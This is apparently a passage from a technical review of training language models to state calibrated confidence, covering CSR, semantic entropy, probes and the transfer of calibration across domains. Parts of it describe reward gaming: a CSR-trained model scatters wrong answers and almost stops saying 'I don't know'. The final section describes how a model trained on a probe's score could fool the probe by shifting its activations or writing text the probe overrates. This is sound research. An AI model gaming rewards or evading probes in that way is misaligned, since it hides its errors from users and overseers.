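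When Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, its ability to rank its answers carried over much better than its ability to state how often they were right. AUROC rose from 0.561 before training to 0.704, but the model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly and its smoothed ECE was 0.459, so its stated confidence probably averaged about 50%. The critic's calibration transferred even less well, with a smoothed ECE of 0.665. Wu and colleagues nonetheless describe calibration as a transferable "meta-skill". *CALIBER* (2026), which also trained on mathematics, reports better calibration on science and trivia questions but treats SimpleQA as a more extreme case.

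If a model's calibration fails to transfer to a new domain but its stated confidence still tends to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, a developer can rescale the confidence using a small set of labels from that domain, without retraining the model. Rescaling can't help where AUROC, which measures this ranking, is close to 0.5, as it was for Lee and Lee's Qwen2.5-7B models.

The labels also describe a particular version of the model. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) trained a model first on tool use and then on chemistry. With a distillation method that didn't correct the confidence targets, the model's ECE on chemistry was 0.513. Using its measured success rate as the target reduced this to 0.126. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate companion model to supply the confidence and tested it on versions of the main model that it wasn't trained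 for. Across stages of the same training run, AUROC stayed between 0.869 and 0.893. The companion also improved the confidence of an RLCR model after 40 training steps, but less consistently at later steps, when the RLCR model presumably differed more from the model whose answers supplied the labels.

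## Can the spread of sampled answers be trained to track correctness?

A model states its confidence separately from its answer, so the confidence can vary when the answer doesn't. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a model trained with RLCR gave the same correct answer in three samples but reported different confidences. They propose training the spread of the answers instead, so that samples agree when they are right and differ when they are wrong. Semantic entropy would then be low for right answers and high for wrong ones, perhaps even for errors that the model repeated in every sample before this training.

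### Calibration with Semantic Reward

Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), samples eight answers to each training question. GPT-4.1 nano judges whether each answer matches the reference answer and whether each pair of answers means the same thing. Let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let a be the share of the other seven samples that agree with it. The reward is

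R = z + λ[z·a + (1 − z)(1 − a)].

A right answer therefore receives a reward of 1 + λa, and a wrong one receives λ(1 − a). If λ = 1, five of eight samples are right and the other three give the same wrong answer, then each right answer receives 1.57 and each wrong one 0.71. If the three wrong answers all differed, each of them would receive 1.

Used alone, the term in brackets can favor wrong answers. If one sample is right and the other seven are all wrong in different ways, the right one gets 0 from this term and the others each get 1. When Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on this term alone, accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 questions. Adding the point for correctness gives the lone right answer 1 and each wrong one λ, so the right answer scores higher only while λ is below 1. Yu and colleagues raise λ from 0.8 to 1.2 during training because they reason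 that isolated right answers are most common early on. With Qwen2.5-7B, this schedule made little difference, giving an ECE of 0.115 compared with 0.118 for a constant λ of 1.

They trained three models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions without the supporting paragraphs, so the models had to answer from memory. "Elsewhere" in the table is the average over three other sets of short factual questions. The signal is semantic entropy over 16 samples, which they converted to a confidence to compute ECE.

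| Model | Training | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.705 | 0.295 | 0.762 | 0.132 |
| | Correctness only | 0.809 | 0.257 | 0.753 | 0.162 |
| | CSR | 0.913 | 0.098 | 0.808 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 0.841 | 0.305 | 0.770 | 0.244 |
| | Correctness only | 0.837 | 0.301 | 0.764 | 0.243 |
| | CSR | 0.926 | 0.115 | 0.848 | 0.109 |
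| Mistral 7B | None | 0.775 | 0.256 | 0.733 | 0.182 |
| | Correctness only | 0.794 | 0.253 | 0.732 | 0.190 |
| | CSR | 0.871 | 0.097 | 0.783 | 0.141 |

CSR improved both measures for all three models, including on questions from datasets they weren't trained on. Accuracy was moderately lower than with correctness-only training. On HotpotQA, correctness-only training raised Llama's accuracy from 19% to 31%, while CSR raised it to 27%.

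The advantage nearly disappeared when the supporting paragraphs were in the prompt. With those paragraphs, Qwen's AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.759 before training, 0.767 after correctness-only training and 0.781 after CSR. The untrained model was already well calibrated there, with an ECE of 0.075, so CSR had less to correct.

The scoring also partly ties correctness to agreement. For AUROC, Yu and colleagues count a question as right if at least half of the 16 samples are right. If 45% of the samples give the right answer and the rest are scattered among wrong ones, a majority vote would be correct, but this scoring counts the question as an error that semantic entropy detected. This affects every row of the table, but CSR may produce more such questions because it scatters wrong answers.

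### When scattering earns more than guessing

Suppose a model's best guess has probability p of being right on each of many similar questions. Giving that guess in every sample earns an average reward of p(1 + λ), while giving a different wrong answer in every sample earns λ. The wrong answers therefore earn more whenever p is below λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.44 at the start of the schedule and 0.55 at the end. For example, a model with a 40% chance of being right gets more reward by giving varied wrong answers than by repeating its best guess.

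The model could also mix the two. Let s be the share of samples that give the best guess, and suppose the rest are wrong and all different. With λ = 1 and many samples, the average reward is

1 + (2p − 1)s².

This is highest at s = 0 if p is below one half and at s = 1 if p is above it. A calibrated model would have s = p, so CSR's reward isn't a proper scoring rule for agreement. With enough training, agreement would be either 0 or 1. Calibration improved in the experiments probably because the untrained models were overconfident and training stopped long before that point. With Qwen3-14B, the original range of λ did reduce accuracy, so Yu and colleagues lowered it to between 0.5 and 0.7.

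CSR also discourages the model from saying "I don't know". Eight such replies all count as wrong and presumably as agreeing, so each earns 0, while eight different invented answers earn λ each. Before training, Llama declined to answer in 12.6% of its HotpotQA samples. Correctness-only training lowered this to 5.3%, and CSR lowered it to 0.1%. Semantic entropy may well flag the invented answers, but a user who sees only one sample loses a clear warning.

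### Teaching a model to vary its wording

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, take a less direct approach. They asked LLaMA3-8B-Instruct each SQuAD question ten times and found that about 12% of its errors were identical every time. They then trained models to vary their wording, expecting the meaning to vary too when a model doesn't know the answer.

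In the supervised version, a language model writes nine paraphrases of the reference answer to each question. A check then discards the whole set if any differ in meaning. Fine-tuning raises the average log-probability of the remaining paraphrases. The preference version uses DPO, with a list of differently worded answers as the preferred response and a list of near-identical ones as the rejected one. All the answers in both lists are meant to have the same meaning, so neither version trains the model to give conflicting answers. Neither version uses labels for the model's own answers.

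The table averages the results over three models and three question sets.

| Training | AUROC of semantic entropy | Accuracy | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.712 | 40.5% | 64.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.736 | 35.5% | 55.2% |
| Varied wording, supervised | 0.749 | 38.6% | 58.5% |
| Varied wording, preference | 0.746 | 41.0% | 65.8% |
| Supervised, then preference | 0.761 | 38.5% | 58.4% |

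Ordinary fine-tuning, which did not aim for varied answers, produced about two thirds of the supervised version's gain in AUROC. Accuracy fell in both cases, which makes the gains harder to interpret. If a model used to answer a question correctly every time and now gives varied wrong answers, AUROC can rise because training has added an error that is easy to detect. The preference version is better evidence, since its AUROC rose by 0.034 with no loss of average accuracy.

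Li and colleagues also set the entropy threshold so that 80% of right answers passed. On NQ-Open, 33.7% of errors also passed before training, compared with 19.0% after supervised training on varied wording. On SQuAD, the share dropped from 30.3% to 22.4%. Untrained models sampled at a higher temperature still did worse than the trained ones. At a temperature of 1.0, the trained models' AUROC averaged 0.053 higher, though this comparison uses whichever trained version did best in each case.

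It's unclear why varied wording should lead to varied meanings. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that instruction tuning generally made models less uncertain about their answers, while the variety of their wording rose in some cases and fell in others, so the two can evidently change separately.

### Listing several answers in one response

A model can also give a spread of answers within a single response. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list three different answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers in the list minus the average Brier score of the confidences. Unlike in CSR, a wrong answer gets no reward for being unusual, so the best list contains the three answers most likely to be right.

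On HotpotQA-Modified, where some questions lack the evidence needed to answer them, 27% of the lists contained the right answer. Three separate samples from an RLCR model contained it 22% of the time. But the first answer's confidence was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.31 compared with 0.13 for RLCR. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, although the right answer was usually missing from the list.

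Calibration was much better on DDXPlus, a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be correct. The first answer had a lower ECE than RLCR (0.01 vs. 0.02) but also lower accuracy (43% vs. 55%). Puri and colleagues did not report AUROC, so it's unknown whether the listed confidences separate right from wrong answers better than a single stated confidence does. Some of the benefit may not require training. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found that prompting models for a probability distribution over answers gave better calibration than prompting for one confidence.

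### Two questions, each answered the same way ten times

Li and colleagues give two questions that show how these methods differ. When asked what substance electrolysis can turn into oxygen and hydrogen, a model always answered "Water", which is right. When asked what color the Denver Broncos wore in Super Bowl 50, it always answered "Orange", but they wore white. Li and colleagues sampled nine answers to each question, but suppose there were ten. Semantic entropy is 0 for both questions, so they tie and AUROC is 0.5. With only one right answer and one wrong answer to compare, AUROC can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

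CSR can't use either question directly, because GRPO uses only differences in reward within a group, and every "Water" earns 1 + λ while every "Orange" earns 0. The answers can change only if training on other questions affects them or if a different answer is eventually sampled.

If nine of the ten answers are "Orange" and one is "Blue", then at λ = 1 "Blue" gets a reward of 1. Each "Orange" agrees with eight of the nine other samples and gets 0.11, so training makes "Blue" more likely. A lone "White", the correct answer, would also get 1, and at λ = 1.2 it would get less than "Blue". If the model ends up answering "Orange" four times, "Blue" three times, "Black" twice and "White" once, semantic entropy is 1.28 nats and AUROC is 1, but the most common answer is still wrong.

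*Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes a wrong response more if training has made it more likely, as measured by ln(new probability / starting probability). This penalty wouldn't single out "Orange" either, because the starting model already gave that answer every time, so its probability has hardly any room to rise.

The actual outputs from training on varied wording are available. The nine answers to the electrolysis question included "Distilled water electrolyzed", "Water solution" and "Water molecules". The nine answers to the uniform question named six color schemes, including deep blue, black-and-gold, and silver-and-gold. The effect on AUROC depends on which answers the judge groups together. The last three rows use these nine answers.

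| Case | Entropy, electrolysis (right) | Entropy, uniforms (wrong) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| CSR, no sample ever differs | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| CSR, other colors appear and spread | 0 | 1.28 | 1 |
| Varied wording, all water answers in one group | 0 | 1.74 | 1 |
| Varied wording, distilled water and water solution grouped separately | 0.94 | 1.74 | 1 |
| Varied wording, each distinct phrase in its own group | 2.04 | 2.04 | 0.5 |

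Li and colleagues report that judges put correct answers into separate groups on NQ-Open, for instance when some samples name the India–Pakistan border in Kashmir and others also name the border elsewhere. Training a model to vary how it phrases answers gives the judge more chances to make this mistake.

A model trained to list answers might give "Water" a confidence of 0.9 and, for the question about uniforms, list orange at 0.5, white at 0.3 and blue at 0.2. Its confidence in the first answer is higher for the question it gets right, so the AUROC of these confidences is 1. But if the model repeats each list in all ten samples, semantic entropy over the lists is still 0, because its uncertainty appears only in the confidences and alternatives within each list.

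### Is the model uncertain, or only varied?

Even a developer who just wants to flag errors has reason to care why wrong answers scatter if the model will face new kinds of questions. A model might learn to vary its answers whenever a question looks obscure. The developer would then miss confident errors on familiar topics and wrongly flag obscure facts the model knows.

CSR needs correctness labels to treat right and wrong answers differently during training. Hwang and Hwang proved that a bonus for variety that treats all answers alike can't do this. After training, the model has no labels, so it can vary its answers more on the questions it would get wrong only if something it computes already distinguishes those questions. CSR's gains on three other question sets suggest that something does, to some extent. However, all three sets contain short factual questions, and Yu and colleagues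 did not test long answers or code.

CSR also beat the untrained and correctness-only models in 23 of 24 comparisons using four other measures of agreement that it hadn't been trained on. Its gains are therefore not specific to semantic entropy. But all four measures use the same sampled answers as semantic entropy, so a model that had learned to vary its answers without being uncertain could still appear uncertain on all of them.

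One example suggests that CSR can preserve real uncertainty. The model was asked who said that one man's vulgarity is another's lyric. The correct answer is Justice Harlan. Before training, the model named George Carlin in 10 of 16 samples and three other people in the rest. After correctness-only training, it named Carlin all 16 times. After CSR, it named Carlin five times and ten other people in the rest. Some of that spread existed before training, but most of the ten names, such as Lillian Hellman, had not appeared in the untrained model's samples. The untrained model may already have given these names a low probability, or the model may have learned to produce new names.

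In the Broncos example, it seems more likely that the model learned to vary its answers. If training had only revealed hidden doubt, "orange" should have remained a common answer, but it appeared in none of the nine samples after training. The low-temperature answer changed from orange to crimson, which is also wrong. Even on the electrolysis question, the low-temperature answer changed from "Water" to "Water electrolyte pair".

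Li and colleagues ran a broader test, using the trained models' semantic entropy to predict the original models' errors. They conclude that the signal transfers, but its average AUROC was 0.692, compared with 0.712 for the original models' own entropy. It did better than the original signal on all three question sets for Qwen, but in only one of six comparisons for the other two models. So in most of these cases, the added variety doesn't seem to have revealed uncertainty that was missing from the original model's sampled answers.

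A more direct test would check whether the spread of answers after training follows the information about errors in the model's activations. The probes in *Too Consistent to Detect* caught many errors that models repeated in every sample, so activations can carry information about an error that the answers don't show. No one has tested CSR or training on varied wording this way.

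## Does trained confidence reflect what the model has encoded internally?

Suppose a model gets about 30% of questions about the founding dates of small towns right, and training has lowered its average stated confidence on them to 30%. Its activations may carry some trace of how well it has stored each date, and training may have linked that trace to its stated confidence. Or the model may have learned only that its answers about small towns are usually wrong, which an outsider could also learn from its past results. In the first case, its stated confidence would be high for the few dates it has stored well and low for the rest, while in the second it would be 30% for every town. The model could be well calibrated in either case, but its confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones only in the first.

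The difference matters most on new questions. Surface cues about which questions are hard should stop working on unfamiliar subjects, and they go out of date as the model improves. The model's internal uncertainty should be useful on any subject, but it can't reveal a false belief that the model has stored as firmly as a true one.

### Can another model predict the errors equally well?

One way to separate the two explanations is to have a second model predict the first model's errors. The second model is given the question but not the first model's activations, so if it does equally well, the prediction doesn't require information that only the first model has. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil et al., 2025) fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and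 Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. When the predictors were also given the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen had learned more of the correct answers.

This test can miss private information, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, therefore looked at questions that one model got right and another got wrong. They fitted probes to the activations of three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had not trained any of these models to state confidence. On factual questions, a probe on the model's own activations beat a probe on another model's activations by about 5%, but it had no advantage in mathematics.

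The 5% may be too high. A probe that predicts Llama's success from Qwen's activations can pick up signs of Qwen's own success, since pairs of models agree on about 80% of factual questions. On questions where the two disagree, those signs mislead the probe. Still, the result is hard to explain unless at least one of the models contains some private information. A model's activations seem to hold information about its own errors that an outsider lacks, but training can improve the model's confidence estimates considerably without using it.

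### Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what the training teaches. Ten open models answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning first. The researchers trained a linear probe on the final layer, together with a small set of weights added inside the model, to predict before each answer how much probability the original model would give the correct option. The added weights left the model unable to answer questions, so the result is a modified copy that predicts how the original will do.

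Yax and colleagues tested the models on topics held out of training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology. Before training, the models' verbally stated confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.04. After training, a probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.73. Because the method of reading confidence also changed, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the training itself. A probe fitted to the models before training might have reached much of the 0.73, but Yax and colleagues did not report that comparison.

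They then compared the trained confidence with accuracy and consistency. They define consistency as 1 − H/ln M, where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. If a model puts 90% of its probability on one of four options and splits the rest evenly, its consistency is 0.69 whichever option that is. Its accuracy is 0.90 if that option is right and 0.03 otherwise.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (r = 0.94) than with its accuracy (r = 0.81). Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it kept choosing the same wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing, although the model's accuracy on many questions was lower. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (r = 0.99) than with consistency (r = 0.84).

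The arithmetic test was much closer to the training data. It consisted of easy multiplications, while the training set had harder multiplications and easy additions. To see whether this closeness was the reason, Yax and colleagues tested each model on all the datasets. In the table, a positive number means that confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency, and a negative number means the reverse.

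| Training questions | Test questions | r with accuracy minus r with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects and medicine | −0.14 |
| Academic subjects or medicine | All datasets | −0.13 |

Individual questions showed the same pattern. The further a test question was from its 100 nearest training questions, the more the model's confidence tended to match consistency instead of accuracy (r = 0.49).

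The order in which the models learned also fits. On academic and medical questions, confidence followed consistency early in training. Later it matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but not on held-out topics, so the models had apparently memorized how they did on particular questions. When the researchers read confidence from the middle of the network instead of the end, it still followed consistency, but it lost most of its ability to track accuracy on arithmetic.

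Both explanations seem partly right. On questions unlike those in training, trained confidence appears to reflect the model's internal uncertainty. On similar questions, it also reflects what the model has learned about its own results. Internal uncertainty doesn't reveal errors the model makes consistently, so trained confidence can reveal those errors only on questions similar to those in training.

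The evidence that the models' confidence draws on an internal state is still indirect. Any model tends to give scattered answers to obscure questions, so confidence could also correlate with consistency if the models had learned to rely on a cue like obscurity. Yax and colleagues did not run a stronger test, which would check whether a model's trained confidence follows its own consistency more closely than another model's.

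Yax and colleagues also suggest that errors a model makes consistently may be undetectable from its internal states. That seems too pessimistic, because the probes in *Too Consistent to Detect* caught many such errors. Part of the difference may be that Yax and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and measured confidence before the model answered.

### A failed attempt with Gemma 3 4B, and a later rescue

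Yax and colleagues used a probe, but a user needs the model to state its confidence in words. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, by the independent researcher Jon-Paul Cacioli, tested whether fine-tuning could teach this to Gemma 3 4B, a small instruction-tuned Google model. On 1,000 trivia questions, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554 before fine-tuning. Probes on the same model scored from 0.619 to 0.837, depending on the layer and token, so the activations held more information than the stated confidence did.

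Cacioli preregistered the method and the success criteria. The model answered each of 2,000 other trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli calls this measure self-consistency, but computing it requires an answer key. If all ten answers were the same wrong answer, their agreement would be 1 but the target confidence would be 5%. The use of an answer key also explains why the measure had an AUROC of 0.999 on the test questions, which agreement alone could hardly reach.

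The registered plan avoided training on wrong answers by keeping only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right. On 963 of these, all ten answers were right and the target confidence was 95%, so the model could do well by stating 95% every time. After training, AUROC was 0.509 and accuracy had fallen from 57.2% to 49.6%, which met the registered rule for stopping.

Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, including the 893 whose most common answer was wrong. AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 that Cacioli measured for token entropy in the untrained model. This run is exploratory because Cacioli designed it after seeing why the registered one had failed. It also covers only one model and one random seed.

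The model now almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its answers were correct 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%, for an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy fell to 49.7%. It had fallen just as much in the filtered run, so training on wrong answers probably didn't cause the drop.

In a control run, Cacioli shuffled the targets among the questions, and AUROC stayed at 0.501, so learning the format was not enough to produce the gain. But the control doesn't show whether the model relied on internal doubt or surface cues, because shuffling breaks the link between the targets and both, a limitation Cacioli acknowledges. On 85% of the training questions, the model's ten answers were either all right or all wrong, so it may have just learned what those two kinds of question look like.

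On MMLU, which was not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The gain may have been small because the model had learned cues specific to trivia, or because it struggled with the change to multiple choice. The trained model also answered MMLU in a new format, and its measured accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, which makes the before-and-after comparison harder to interpret.

### Training on raw consistency

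Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used larger models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They sampled several answers to each training question and computed the share that matched the most common one. They then measured how often the most common answer was right at each level of agreement, and fine-tuned the model to give that answer with that accuracy as its confidence. For example, if unanimous answers are right 70% of the time, the model is trained to state about 70% confidence in every unanimous answer.

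This worked well on new questions from the training datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Accuracy across the datasets hardly changed, so the AUROC gain did not come from the model answering differently, as it might have in Cacioli's experiment.

Steyvers and colleagues also tried skipping the lookup and using the raw share as the target. The results for GPT-4.1-mini, trained and tested on the same dataset, were:

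| Dataset | AUROC, raw share | AUROC, with lookup | ECE, raw share | ECE, with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The model's answers to the same question agreed with each other more often than they were correct, so training on the raw share of matching answers made its stated confidence too high. That confidence ranked answers about as well as it did when the share was first corrected against an answer key. A developer without an answer key can only train on the raw share and should expect the same overconfidence.

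The lookup also gives a wrong answer that the model repeats every time the same target as a right one, so it can lower confidence in both but can't separate them. Cacioli's targets do separate them, because Cacioli checked each question's answers against the key. But the results of Yax and colleagues suggest that a model mostly can't learn to make that distinction for unseen questions that are far from the training data.

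### Stated confidence compared with probes

If training fully connected a model's stated confidence to its internal doubt, a probe on the same model would add no information. Before any such training, the connection appears weak. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied base and instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that had no special training in stating confidence. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model answered correctly. They fitted a second probe to predict the confidence the model would state. The two probes' weight vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

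They conclude that the model encodes its chance of being right but doesn't use it when stating confidence. The geometry alone doesn't establish this, because two perpendicular probes can have strongly correlated outputs. The covariance of their outputs is w₁ᵀΣw₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the probes' weight vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This can be large even when w₁ᵀw₂ is zero.

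Miao and Ungar's intervention is better evidence. For each question, they added a vector to the model's activations to push its stated confidence toward the accuracy probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. They had fitted the probe with correctness labels, and in effect they made the model repeat the probe's estimate. The activations therefore contained a useful estimate, but ordinary training might not teach the model to report it.

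Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, examined a model before and after reinforcement learning with the same calibration reward formula as RLCR. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. A token-by-token comparison showed that training had changed the probabilities of the confidence digits and little else. The activations also kept nearly the same geometry at every layer, with similarity scores close to 1, where 1 means the same structure.

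Guo and colleagues converted the activations of intermediate layers into token predictions to trace how the model forms its confidence number. In the base model, right and wrong answers both got high numbers. After training, the late layers shifted many of the wrong answers toward low numbers. The researchers infer that training sharpened a confidence signal that was already there.

That is plausible, but a model relying on surface cues would produce the same results. A pretrained model already encodes a question's topic and obscurity, and training could connect the confidence digits to those features without changing the rest of the activations. The layer-by-layer results indicate that training mostly changed the readout, but they don't show which information the readout uses.

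Other training changes the model's internals more. Guo and colleagues trained another version to write an "uncertain" marker in the middle of its reasoning. The model earned 5 points for a right answer without the marker and 3.5 with it, and 0 points for a wrong answer with the marker and −2 without it. The late layers of this version moved steadily away from those of the base model.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with stated confidence in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. The probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. Forecasts that the model gave a 93% chance came true only 70% of the time. But the AUROC was 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated confidence, so the stated confidence already contained about as much information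 for ranking forecasts as the probe could find. The probe's better calibration may come mainly from the labels used to fit it, and rescaling the stated confidence with the same labels might have closed much of the gap.

In two GLM models that the researchers did not train for forecasting, the probes had higher AUROCs (0.768 and 0.783) than stated confidence (0.669 and 0.691). Training on forecasts may have brought the Eternis model's stated confidence closer to what the model encodes, but the comparison is only suggestive because the models are different.

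The most relevant case is a version of Qwen3-8B that Sarfati and colleagues trained with DCPO, which rewards correctness and calibration separately. On competition mathematics, a probe of the model's activations detected errors with an AUROC of 0.929. The best signal from the model's output, which was token probability rather than stated confidence, had an AUROC of 0.865. Without DCPO, the figures were 0.894 and 0.752. So even after calibration training, the activations held information about errors that the output did not convey. However, after rescaling, stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe (ECE of 0.125 vs. 0.143).

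*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that under RLCR, stated confidence stays concentrated on a few high values. This may partly explain why stated confidence still misses some of the information in the activations after training, since the reward can do little to reinforce low confidence on wrong answers if the model almost never expresses it. Fine-tuning the model to use a wider range of values before reinforcement learning gave better Brier scores and AUROC throughout training.

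### Which trained signals carry over?

The ability to rank answers carries over to new subjects better than calibration does, and neither reliably carries over to a new way of asking for confidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested both kinds of transfer. Their models stated their confidence as a number and also said which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. The table averages GPT-4.1-mini's results over three datasets not used in training, which cover common misconceptions, medicine and law. The last column shows the chance that the model picks the question on which its own sampled answers agree more.

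| Trained to | AUROC of stated confidence | ECE | Picks the more consistent question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| State a number | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Compare two questions | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Do both | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

Training the model to state its confidence as a number raised AUROC on all three datasets. The effect on calibration was less reliable, and ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18 on the misconceptions dataset. We would expect this if the model had learned to report how consistent its answers are. Consistency is informative on most subjects, but the same level of consistency corresponds to different accuracy on different subjects. Misconceptions should be a particularly bad case, since a model may repeat a popular falsehood every time.

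How well a signal transfers also depends on how different the subjects are. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained predictors that worked on new datasets within a domain but did much worse across domains, such as from factual recall to mathematics. The companion model in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* did better, remaining well calibrated on factual questions after learning from mathematics. It had learned from several stages of the main model's training, which may have helped.

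More surprisingly, training a model to state its confidence as a number did not improve its ability to compare its confidence on two questions, or vice versa. A model that had learned to use its internal uncertainty information should be able to use it for both tasks. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learn two separate routines. Another possibility is that both tasks draw on the same internal information, but training connects that information only to the output format being trained. The benefit of training on both tasks fits this explanation somewhat better, although it was not consistent. In Llama-3.1-70B, joint training improved the stated confidence but lowered the comparison score from 0.69 to 0.66.

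Models without confidence training are also sensitive to how someone asks for their confidence. When Miao and Ungar asked a model only to rate its chance of solving a problem, the activation directions for high confidence and high accuracy were somewhat aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When they asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking a model to be honest about its internal probabilities does not by itself make its stated confidence follow them. A developer who trains a model to state percentages should therefore test it again before relying on its comparisons or on confidence it gives in another form.

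## Does a probe still work after its score has been used in training?

Probes can detect errors that a model's output doesn't reveal, so a developer might want to train on a probe's score. Researchers disagree about whether to train on a model's internals. *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (Neel Nanda, 2026) argues for at least studying it. The risk that the probe stops working after training depends largely on how its score is used to update the model's weights.

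### Loss penalties and policy gradients

One option is to add the score to the loss. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, use

L = L_text + λ·s, where s = σ(w·h).

L_text is the usual loss for predicting the training text, h is the model's activations, w is the probe's fixed weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To lower the loss, training works out how a small change in each of the model's weights θ would affect it. For the penalty, this gradient is

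λ·s(1 − s)·∇θ(w·h).

The gradient passes through the probe, so every update pushes w·h down. Suppose the probe gives a false claim a score of 0.8, so w·h is 1.39. Lowering w·h to −1.39 would reduce the score to 0.2. The model could do this by no longer making the claim, but changing only its activations would lower the penalty just as much.

Reinforcement learning uses the score differently. The model writes several responses y to a prompt x, the probe's score serves as the reward R(y), and the update follows the policy gradient:

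average of A(y)·∇θ ln π(y | x), where A(y) = R(y) − the group's average reward.

The score only determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of each response. If four responses get rewards of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is 0.4, so A, the reward minus the average, is +0.4, 0, −0.2 and −0.2. Training makes the response with the 0.8 reward more likely and the two with 0.2 less likely. Training does not compute how the activations would have to change to raise the score of a given text.

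If the probe runs on the model being trained, the reward also depends on the weights. The exact gradient of the average reward has a second term, the average of ∇θ R(y), which the policy gradient leaves out. The activations can still drift as a side effect of learning to write different text, but training would not reinforce a drift that raised all four scores by 0.1, because every A would stay the same.

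A developer can run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the finished text, so the same text always gets the same score. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* that the model being trained then can't raise its reward by shifting the activations the probe reads.

Freezing the copy doesn't stop the model from raising its reward by writing text that the probe overrates. If a probe gives high scores to any correction with an exact date, training will make exact dates more common, including wrong ones.

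Wolf and colleagues trained a model to write programming puzzles that a smaller model would solve in one to three of eight attempts. The reward was the score of a probe on a frozen model, which predicted whether a puzzle would qualify. The probe was a weak predictor, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 (the average of its accuracy on puzzles that qualify and on those that don't, where 0.5 is guessing). But training on its score raised the share of puzzles that qualified from 10.1% to 20.0%, as measured by running the smaller model. The puzzles also became less varied. After training, 74% were about sorting, whereas the most common topic before training made up 32%. When the reward was the lower of two probes' scores, the most common topic still made up 69% of the puzzles, and 17.3% of the puzzles qualified. Wolf and colleagues also warn that a fixed probe can become less accurate as the trained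 model's output moves away from the text used to fit the probe.

There is some direct evidence that a probe stays reliable if training doesn't pass gradients through it. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) cites a November 2026 experiment by Fel and colleagues in which a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable even though training used its score, as long as no gradient passed through the probe.

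### How *Features as Rewards* trained a model to fix its claims

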